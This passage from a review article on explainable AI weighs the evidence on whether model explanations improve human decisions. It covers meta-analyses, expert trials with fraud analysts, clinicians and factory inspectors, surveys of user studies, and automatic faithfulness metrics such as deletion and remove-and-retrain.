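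Haag counted advice with a confidence score as unexplained advice, and the comparison included 7,706 participants. The estimated effect of 0.09 standard deviations is statistically significant (p = .02, interval 0.01 to 0.16) but tiny. In Bansal and colleagues' beer task, where team accuracy had a standard deviation of 5 points, it would be a gain of less than half a percentage point.

Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated the studies for risk of bias from problems such as unclear random assignment or the exclusion of participants after assignment. Explanations improved performance by 0.05 in studies at low risk (not significant), 0.11 in studies with some concerns, and 0.28 in studies at high risk. Leaving out the high-risk studies reduced the overall estimate to 0.07 (p = .06).

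The effect did not differ significantly between types of explanation either. The estimates were 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for examples of similar cases, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which show what change to the input would alter the output. Haag measured the share of decisions that were correct, so even a real gain could come from people following a mostly accurate AI more often.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that performance did not differ significantly between experiments with explanations and those without. This comparison is weaker evidence than Haag's, because the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. The relative skill of people and AI made a much larger difference. Combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

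Vaccaro and colleagues discuss one team that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI alone. On bird photos, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust advice about it. If so, what people already know may matter more than whether the AI gives explanations.

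### Whether people can learn from feedback

Most of these experiments never told participants whether their decisions were correct. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes human-AI teams look worse than they could be, because people can hardly learn when to trust an AI if they never find out when it was wrong.

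Berger and colleagues re-examined all 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback. Only 10 papers had conditions with feedback, and these supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes. The table shows how the combinations performed relative to the better of the person and the AI alone, with 95% credible intervals:

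| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| AI explained its advice | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

When the AI explained its advice, results with feedback were better by 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Feedback made no clear difference when the AI gave no explanation. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is.

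The evidence for this is limited. Only 24 effect sizes come from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and their estimate is compatible with no benefit. Of the estimates in the table, only the loss with explanations and no feedback is clearly different from zero.

No study randomly assigned feedback, and Berger and colleagues call their results correlational, so the difference may have other causes. For instance, researchers who give feedback might also choose tasks that are easier to learn. Adding Vaccaro and colleagues' other variables to the analysis, one at a time, did not change the direction of the effects, but this cannot rule out unrecorded differences.

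People and an AI can also perform well together without the explanations having contributed. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every item and found complementary performance in every group that had the AI's help. Taken alone, the groups with explanations would support Berger and colleagues' pattern, but people who saw only the AI's confidence did just as well. A better test would randomize both feedback and explanations and measure whether the benefit of explanations depends on feedback.

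If the effect is real, it may be hard to reproduce outside the laboratory. Doctors may not learn for weeks what happened to a patient they sent home, and a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning. In three studies with data on individual decisions, they found that participants learned to agree more with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals.

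### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) explains the mixed results differently. It argues that an explanation helps people make better decisions only if it makes the AI's answer easier to verify. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that says so, the reader can confirm the answer at once. But if it calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest of the review to find out that the reviewer thought the film was terrible. Even if the highlighted words are the ones that led the model to its answer, they don't show whether the answer is right.

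Many problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. In a maze, for example, finding a path may take a long search, but following a marked path is quick. This check may still be incomplete. If the marked path crosses a wall, the AI's reasoning was wrong, but the maze may still have an exit. If the question is which of three exits has the shortest path, Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to all three.

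They reviewed experiments on 29 tasks. In five of these, they judged that the explanations allowed verification, and all five showed complementary performance. In 21 others, including sepsis treatment and fraud detection, they found neither verification nor complementary performance. The remaining three showed complementary performance without verification, but people did just as well with only the AI's recommendation and confidence.

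This pattern depends on Fok and Weld's own classification of the experiments, which is not certain in every case. They count a trivia experiment among the five successes, but Bansal and colleagues, a team that included both Fok and Weld, had earlier listed it as not showing complementary performance. That team also noted that the AI's exact accuracy on the experiment's questions had not been reported.

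Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran a more direct test in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They propose that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the risk of accepting a wrong one, so many will accept the advice if checking the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task. Across five experiments, 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

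Drawing the path made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in large ones, where solving them alone took much more effort. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information but were harder to follow, and people who got them accepted more wrong answers than those who saw the drawn path. None of the 15 people who saw a path that turned blue after crossing a wall accepted a wrong answer. Overreliance also fell when the bonus for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents.

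Participants got feedback during training but not during the main task. Explanations can therefore reduce overreliance without continuous feedback if people can check them against the problem. But Vasconcelos and colleagues designed the explanations so that the path went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong, and only then. Few real explanations separate right from wrong answers so clearly. The explanation of a medical prediction, for instance, may have no obvious fault even when the prediction is wrong.

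Another way to reduce overreliance is to make people think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) notes evidence that people treat explanations as a general sign of competence instead of judging their content, and proposes "cognitive forcing functions", such as making the user wait before seeing the AI's explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, such measures reduced acceptance of both wrong and right advice. In the example with 100 choices, if both acceptance rates fell by the same amount, people would catch more errors but be less accurate overall.

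Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. The encyclopedia sentence about Einstein is useful even if the AI did not use it to produce its answer.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can give reasons for its answer in ordinary prose. These reasons usually support the answer and may not describe how the model reached it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of such reasons in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Participants answered difficult factual questions with help from an invented language model called Theta, whose responses the researchers had prepared with real systems. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was correct and whether it came with supporting details or links to sources, and every participant saw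 a mixture of these conditions.

Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Links to sources increased reliance on correct answers by a smaller amount and reduced reliance on incorrect ones. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, since sources let people check an answer against something outside the response.

People also relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contradicted itself. But only 3 of the 12 explanations for incorrect answers contained contradictions, and these had arisen naturally, so the questions may account for part of the difference. If a language model wrote more consistent explanations for its wrong answers, people would lose this warning sign.

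*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar experiment. Natural-language explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% (p = .007). People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, but this difference was not significant (p = .515). The results are consistent with either a small improvement in catching errors or a decline as large, measured in odds, as the gain on correct advice.

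The experiment's measure of "appropriate reliance", which combines following correct advice with overriding wrong advice, rose by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* warns against concluding from this rise that explanations made people better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. Readers could easily draw that conclusion without the separate results for each kind of advice.

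### When accepting wrong advice is reasonable

People can reason well and still accept wrong advice. Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a person who would do worse alone cannot tell which answers are wrong. That person should accept all 100 answers, which leads to 80 correct decisions but an overreliance rate of 100%, because they accept all 20 wrong answers. Fok and Weld therefore suggest judging reliance by whether the person had good reason to expect the AI to do better, not by how the case turned out.

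*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) sets a stricter condition, which requires researchers to give participants enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best choice before calling their decisions biased. This information includes how the researchers will score each outcome and enough about the cases to estimate how likely each outcome is. Of 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those met this condition in at least one experimental group.

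Hullman and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary experiment in which people decide whether to book flights. An AI predicts delays, and participants lose 50 cents each time they book a delayed flight or turn down a punctual one. They know that the AI is right 80% of the time and see a vaguely described confidence score, but they don't know how often flights are delayed. One group also sees LIME explanations and follows wrong advice more often, so the imaginary researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance.

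A simplified calculation, which ignores the confidence score, shows why the missing information matters. Suppose the AI is right about 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones, and it predicts a delay. If half of all flights are late, the chance of a delay is 80%, and the best choice is not to book. If only one flight in ten is late, the chance is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31%

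and the best choice is to book. Participants who follow the same advice are therefore making a good decision in one case and a bad one in the other, and they have no way of knowing which case they are in.

The comparisons between randomly assigned groups remain valid despite this criticism. If people who see explanations accept more wrong advice than people who don't, the explanations caused the difference, whether or not anyone was irrational. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch a model's errors would need to know about this effect either way.

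Hullman and colleagues recommend comparing people's results with the best that anyone could achieve with the same information, to distinguish misused explanations from uninformative ones. For Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, that would mean calculating how much a perfect reasoner could gain from seeing the highlighted words in addition to the confidence score. If that gain is close to zero, training people to read the highlights more carefully would not help them catch more errors.

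## Studies with experts on real tasks

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or online workers, not people who do the task for a living. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) sets four requirements for an application-grounded evaluation: a task that people will do with the deployed system, scored by what the organisation wants to achieve; real data; real users; and a design that isolates the effect of the explanation. Realistic time limits also matter, since a worker with ten seconds per case may have no time to read an explanation.

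To separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the model's output, a study needs three groups or phases, called arms. Experts work without the model in the first arm, see its output in the second, and see the output with an explanation in the third. The difference between the first two arms measures the value of the output, and the difference between the last two measures the value of adding the explanation.

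*Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that predicts dangerous drops in blood oxygen and shows which factors raise or lower the risk. Five anaesthetists judged the risk from replayed recordings of operations, with the system's help on about half of the cases. When they predicted the next five minutes, their AUC was 0.66 without help and 0.78 with it. The model alone scored 0.81, and the anaesthetists never saw its prediction without the explanation, so the prediction could account for the whole improvement. When they departed from the prediction, they were more likely to be wrong than right. Hospitals still make little use of such models at the bedside, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026).

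These studies also need to include cases where the model's advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit from explanations, but participants saw only correct advice, so the benefit could come entirely from their following the advice more often.

### Three fraud analysts, studied twice

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) studied an online retailer's fraud-prevention system, in which a model scores each payment and analysts review those it is least certain about. Three professional analysts accepted or declined 1,300 payments. They worked first with the payment data alone, then with the model's score as well, and finally with an added explanation that listed the six most important features. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built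 from decision trees.

| 2021 study | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

The score made the analysts faster but less accurate (p = .08, significant at the study's threshold of .10). They were more accurate with each type of explanation than with the score alone, though not significantly. They were most accurate with no model.

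Amarasinghe and colleagues ran a new study with the same retailer and the same three analysts, using payments the analysts had not seen before. Fraudulent payments made up 15% of the sample, the real rate among reviewed payments, instead of half as in the first study. Analysts could also escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. Each arm had 500 payments instead of 200 or 300. In two new arms, the analysts saw fake explanations, which listed either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in a payment's time stamp.

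The researchers also replaced accuracy with a measure of money, percent dollar regret:

regret = revenue lost through wrong decisions / revenue from perfect decisions

The study assumes different costs for two mistakes that accuracy weights equally. Declining a legitimate $100 order costs $80, because the retailer has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer's future orders, worth $300. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300, because the retailer loses the goods, pays fees and attracts more fraud.

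| 2022 study | Regret | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 |

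This time the score made the analysts more accurate (p = .03) and saved 28 seconds per payment. The times include an assumed ten minutes for every escalation, so about 22 of those seconds come from analysts escalating less often. Adding explanations made no significant difference to regret or accuracy, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts down. Analysts using LIME had the highest accuracy and the highest regret. They approved more payments, which raises accuracy when fraud is rare but lets through more fraud, which is the more expensive mistake.

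Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the contrast between the studies to the changes in design. They also incorrectly describe the 2021 gain from explanations as statistically significant. The effect of the score itself reversed between the studies, but neither found that adding explanations to the score significantly improved accuracy.

The different fraud rates don't explain this reversal. Suppose the analysts in 2021 had caught the same share of fraud and declined the same share of legitimate payments in a sample with 15% fraud. With data only, their accuracy would have been

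0.15 × 0.359 + 0.85 × (1 − 0.157) = 77%

which is almost exactly the 2022 result. With explanations it would have been 78% to 80%, a few points below 2022. With the score alone it would have been 72%, ten points below. The calculation assumes that analysts would behave the same way if fraud were rarer, but it suggests that the unusual result was the 2021 score-only arm, which had just 200 payments. Its low accuracy made the explanations look helpful. Chance could have produced it, or the fixed order of the phases.

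The order also complicates the comparison with fake explanations. Of the explanation types, the analysts saw SHAP first and the fakes last, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that they had learned to ignore explanations by then. The analysts were less confident with the fakes, however, so they did notice a difference. With LIME they felt sure of 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% with the score alone, but they performed no better. In interviews, one analyst said they ignored explanations that made no sense, while another said they carefully checked explanations against the data.

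### Clinicians and a biased model

A much larger trial tested whether explanations protect experts from a faulty model. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (2023) describes the trial, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in the medical journal JAMA. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to judge how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes for each patient.

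Participants diagnosed two cases without AI and then six with it. The predictions came from a standard model for three of the six and from a deliberately biased model for the other three. One biased model, for example, predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of the X-ray areas the model had used.

Without AI, 73.0% of diagnoses were correct. The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them. The heat maps therefore recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss, but the 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have recovered more than half of the loss or none of it.

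For patients over 80, the maps highlighted signs such as low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. To use this clue, a clinician had to work out that the model was estimating the patient's age from the bones. That takes more inference than noticing highlighted snow behind a wolf. Healthcare Dive also reported that nearly 67% of participants did not know that models could be systematically biased, so many had no reason to look for such a fault.

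*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and SmoothGrad maps. Only the first increase was statistically significant. The surgeons completed the conditions in that order, so practice may have contributed to both increases.

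### Factory workers and radiologists

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues report a clearly positive result from two experiments. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers had 35 minutes to inspect photos of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. All saw an AI quality score and a reference photo of a faultless board. Some, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of where the inspected board seemed to differ from a faultless one. In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with either a score alone or a score and a heat map.

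The main outcome was balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on the faulty and faultless images.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
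| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The gains in balanced accuracy were significant for both workers (p = .001) and radiologists (p = .01), and the heat maps did not slow either group. But the radiologists did not find more lesions. Their accuracy improved because they raised fewer false alarms, and they also overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes. This looks like the greater compliance with the AI that also raised accuracy in some of the experiments with laypeople.

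Both experiments provide little evidence on how well people catch the AI's mistakes. Based on its published accuracy, the AI was wrong about only five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays. For the workers, the difference in the last row amounts to half a board per person.

Factory workers could easily check a heat map by comparing the marked spot on the board with the same spot in the reference photo. Radiologists had no lesion-free picture of the same patient's lungs to compare. The results fit Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they make an answer easier to verify. Expertise seems to have mattered less, because heat maps also improved balanced accuracy by 6.3 points when online workers did the factory task.

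Neither experiment tested people working without AI. Factory workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI alone, which reached 95.6%. They might have done better without the score, as the fraud analysts did in 2021. If so, part of the heat map's benefit would come from offsetting harm caused by the score. The comparison is still useful to a factory that has already decided to show workers the score.

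### What a few experts can show

Experts are scarce. Amarasinghe and colleagues tested all three analysts available for the retailer's reviews, and Senoner and colleagues recruited an entire factory shift. An organisation can learn a good deal about its own staff from such a study, but the results are weaker evidence about staff elsewhere. Having the three analysts review more payments would make the results for them more precise, but it wouldn't show how much other analysts differ from them.

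The results are imprecise even for the three analysts, because 500 payments with a 15% fraud rate include only about 75 fraudulent ones. The analysts caught 49.3% of the fraud with the score alone and 38.4% with SHAP. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for that difference runs from 27 points worse with SHAP to 5 points better, so the study cannot rule out serious harm from the explanations.

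Comparisons between separate groups of people need many participants. With 24 people in each of two groups, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. The effect on Siemens workers was about 1.0. To detect the average effect in Haag's meta-analysis, 0.09, with the same probability, researchers would need about 1,900 people per group. Recent expert trials are much smaller. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), for instance, describes a randomized experiment with 23 to 30 participants in each of four groups. A null result from a trial this small rules out only a large benefit, and any statistically significant effect is likely to be an overestimate.

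### Engineers as the intended users

Machine-learning engineers may use explanations more than doctors and fraud analysts do. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. Where organisations had deployed explanations, the main users were engineers debugging their own models. Explanations often conflicted with experts' understanding of the subject, which made organisations reluctant to show them to end users. Some methods were also too slow to run live or risked exposing private data. Most of the organisations already using explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, so they may not be typical.

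Bhatt and colleagues list eight deployed uses of explanations, and all eight organisations judged their explanations by a formal measure. Three of the uses were for loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators, and the measure for these was completeness. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that attributions can satisfy completeness and still be misleading.

If engineers are the main users, an application-grounded study should observe engineers. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company an income dataset, a trained model and one of two tools. One tool showed SHAP values, and the other showed the curves of an additive model, the type that Caruana and colleagues had used for pneumonia.

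The task contained six problems that data scientists had described in earlier interviews. For example, the experimenters changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, the average age, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. This made the model's predictions spike at 38. Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though the questions directed them to each one and any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. Only four participants noticed the problem with age. One participant who saw the spike said "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". On average, participants rated their confidence in understanding the displays at 5.6 out of 7.

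Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw displays with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants rated the model less reasonable but just as ready for deployment, and they were no more likely to voice suspicions about it. People read the additive model's curves more accurately than the SHAP displays. Neither study had a group without a tool, so the results don't show whether the data scientists missed problems because the tools misled them or would have done so anyway.

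## What researchers measure, and whether cheap tests predict costly ones

Few researchers test a new explanation method on people before they publish it. *Position* reports a survey of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, mostly from 2023 and 2024. A language model answered the same 20 questions about each paper. By its count, 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness and 11% claimed to include a user study. The survey team checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22, so the percentages are approximate.

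The team also questioned 34 researchers and practitioners who had used after-the-fact explanations in a recent project. Only four (11.8%) had run a user study. More had compared the explanations with expert knowledge (44.1%), done a sanity check suited to the subject (38.2%) or used a quantitative measure (35.3%). Almost a quarter had not checked whether the explanations were correct, and 44.1% said they had not known how to judge the explanations' quality. About three quarters still felt that the explanations had helped moderately or significantly. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study were also confident, but they missed most of the problems present.

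Other surveys give very different figures for the share of papers with user studies. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* reports 22%, while *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.7%.

| Survey | Papers counted | With a human study |
|---|---|---|
| *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* | 312 that introduced a method at twelve large conferences, 2014–2020 | 22% |
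| *Position* | 617 on explainability at three conferences | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 with explainability terms in the title or abstract | 0.7% |

Suh and colleagues started with every matching paper in Scopus, a large research database, and searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". This left 253 papers. They read these, dropped 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the rest had tested an explanation on people. They counted the other 18,000 papers as having no human test without reading them. Their published list of search terms omits "user study", probably the most common name for such a test. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold undercount would put the share of papers with a human test at only 7%, but the undercount could be larger. Their collection also presumably includes many papers that apply an existing method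 such as SHAP to new data, where there was less reason to run a user study.

The drop from 22% to 11% isn't good evidence of a decline either, because *Position* includes papers on mechanistic interpretability, which often have no intended end user. *Position* also applied the same procedure to a computer-vision conference and a language-processing conference from 2025, and found that about 19% and 20% of the relevant papers claimed a user study. So a reasonable estimate is that between one in ten and one in five relevant papers at leading conferences claim a user study. Tests with experts are much rarer. In the 2014–2020 survey, domain experts took part in 23% of the user studies, which is about 5% of all the papers.

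Many of the human tests are also weak. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some used only two or three experts. Many only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad alternative, such as an explanation full of grammatical errors.

### How the main automatic scores work

Some automatic scores check whether a saliency map highlights the object a person would point to. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest pixel falls inside a box someone has drawn around the object. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area shared by the box and the highlighted region by the total area the two cover. As *AttributionLab* (2023) notes, the network may use different features from the ones people use. For example, a map would lose points for correctly showing that a network recognises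 wolves by the snow.

*RISE* (2018) proposed two scores that compare the map with the model's behaviour instead. The deletion score works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least important, according to the map.
2. Remove the highest-ranked pixels, for example by painting them grey, and record the model's probability for the class.
3. Keep removing pixels in order until none are left.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

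If the map ranks the important pixels highest, the probability falls early and the area is small. For example, if the probability starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 as each quarter of the pixels is removed, the area is about 0.29. If a random ranking gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, the area is about 0.54. The insertion score instead starts from a blank image and adds the most important pixels first, so a large area is good.

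The two scores can favour different methods. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharper maps do better on deletion, while more spread-out maps do better on insertion because they add useful secondary information to the blank image. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that some researchers stop the test after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

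A more basic problem is that the model has never seen images with grey holes in them, so its probability may fall because the image looks strange, not because the missing pixels were important. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photos with a constant colour. A network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photos altered in the same way reached 63.53%, which shows that the altered photos still contained most of the information and the original network could not use it.

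Their alternative, remove and retrain (ROAR), includes this extra training in the test. They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. A better map should cause a larger drop in accuracy. They also ran the test with a random ranking and with an edge detector, neither of which depends on the model.

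Hooker and colleagues showed what the retraining adds with an artificial dataset of 16 features, only four of which were informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed uninformative features, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until they had removed all 12 uninformative features.

In tests on three collections of photos, maps from the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than the random ranking. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single map from the method whose maps it averages. Two variants, one that squares the noisy maps before averaging them and one that takes their variance, did far better than random.

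ROAR tests new networks, not the one that produced the maps, so *GANMEX* (2020) describes it as more of an indicator of which features matter in the dataset. This seriously limits its use for debugging. Suppose a network relies on a hospital tag to estimate bone age, and a map correctly highlights the tag. With the tag removed, a new network may learn to use the bones and be just as accurate, so ROAR would give the map a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone, which is why they remove pixels in several steps.

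A retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. If a map picks out a bird perfectly, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that the network can use to identify the bird.

Blurry maps also seem to have an advantage. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), GradCAM scored slightly better than the paper's own method, but the gap closed when the researchers smoothed their maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurriness.

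Researchers can avoid both the strange images and the retraining by planting the right answer in the data. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) gave reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The trained model was over 97% accurate, so it must have used these words, which were the only clue to the label. People often read a model's attention scores, its internal weights on each word, as a measure of importance. If that reading were valid, nearly all the attention would have fallen on the planted words. Only 8.6% did, though the words made up 7.9% of the text.

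This is strong evidence against using attention as an explanation for that model. A good result would be harder to interpret, because a model that depends on a single planted word may be much easier to explain than one that combines thousands of natural clues. The test also needs a normal model for comparison, because in Adebayo and colleagues' X-ray experiments, maps highlighted the planted tag even when the network did not use it.

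### From automatic scores to human results

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested whether scores based on bounding boxes predict how much an attribution map helps people. They showed photos to 320 laypeople, along with a network's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Each person judged 30 photos, either from ImageNet or from a set of 120 dog breeds. The network was right on a third of the photos and wrong on another third, and the researchers had subtly altered the rest to fool it.

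Some participants also saw a map from GradCAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that most raise the network's confidence. Others saw a map of the most eye-catching object, made without the network, or the three most similar training photos with the same label. These are the percentages of correct judgments:

| Shown besides the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
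|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| GradCAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map made without the network | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training photos | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with the similar photos than with GradCAM or the map made without the network. On dog breeds, they did significantly worse with either the similar photos or extremal perturbation than with no explanation.

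Nguyen and colleagues then took the 150 photos from each set that the network had labelled correctly and compared each map's score with people's accuracy on that photo. For GradCAM on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.22 for IoU, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for a stricter version of IoU. The other correlations, for GradCAM on dogs and extremal perturbation on both sets, were between −0.12 and 0.07. Even at the highest correlation, 0.22, the score accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's accuracy.

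The true relationship may be stronger than these figures. The 161 participants each judged 30 ImageNet photos, but these judgements were divided among 450 photos and five conditions, so only about two people saw each photo in each condition. Accuracy measured on two people is very noisy, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. The comparison also leaves out every photo that the network got wrong. On the remaining photos, "accuracy" means accepting the network's label, so the correlations cannot show whether a well-placed map helps people catch errors.

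Colin and colleagues made a similar comparison with the deletion score. They tested six attribution methods in each of three prediction tasks. For each method and task, they divided people's accuracy with explanations by accuracy without them and combined the results from all three rounds into a usefulness score, where 1 means no benefit. GradCAM scored 1.34 on huskies and wolves, 1.10 on leaves and 0.90 on foxes.

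In the two tasks where maps helped, some of the least useful methods were among the best by the deletion score. Colin and colleagues describe the relationship as weak and possibly negative, and they worry that a focus on faithfulness makes explanations less useful. They don't report a correlation coefficient, and each task has only six methods, so a correlation would have to exceed 0.81 in either direction to be significant at the .05 level. The data are stronger evidence against a dependable positive relationship than for a negative one.

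Deletion may still be a good measure of faithfulness despite the weak correlation. As with the foxes, a map can correctly show which parts of an image a network uses and still not help anyone predict its output. Colin and colleagues found that maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike. This similarity tracked usefulness much better than the deletion score did, but they have not yet tested whether that holds on new tasks.

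### From ratings and simplified tasks to decisions

Human-grounded tests are supposed to come closer to real use. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues compared a simplified task with a real decision, using the same 24 photos of meals for both, in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each plate, and was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgements by showing either four similar plates or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

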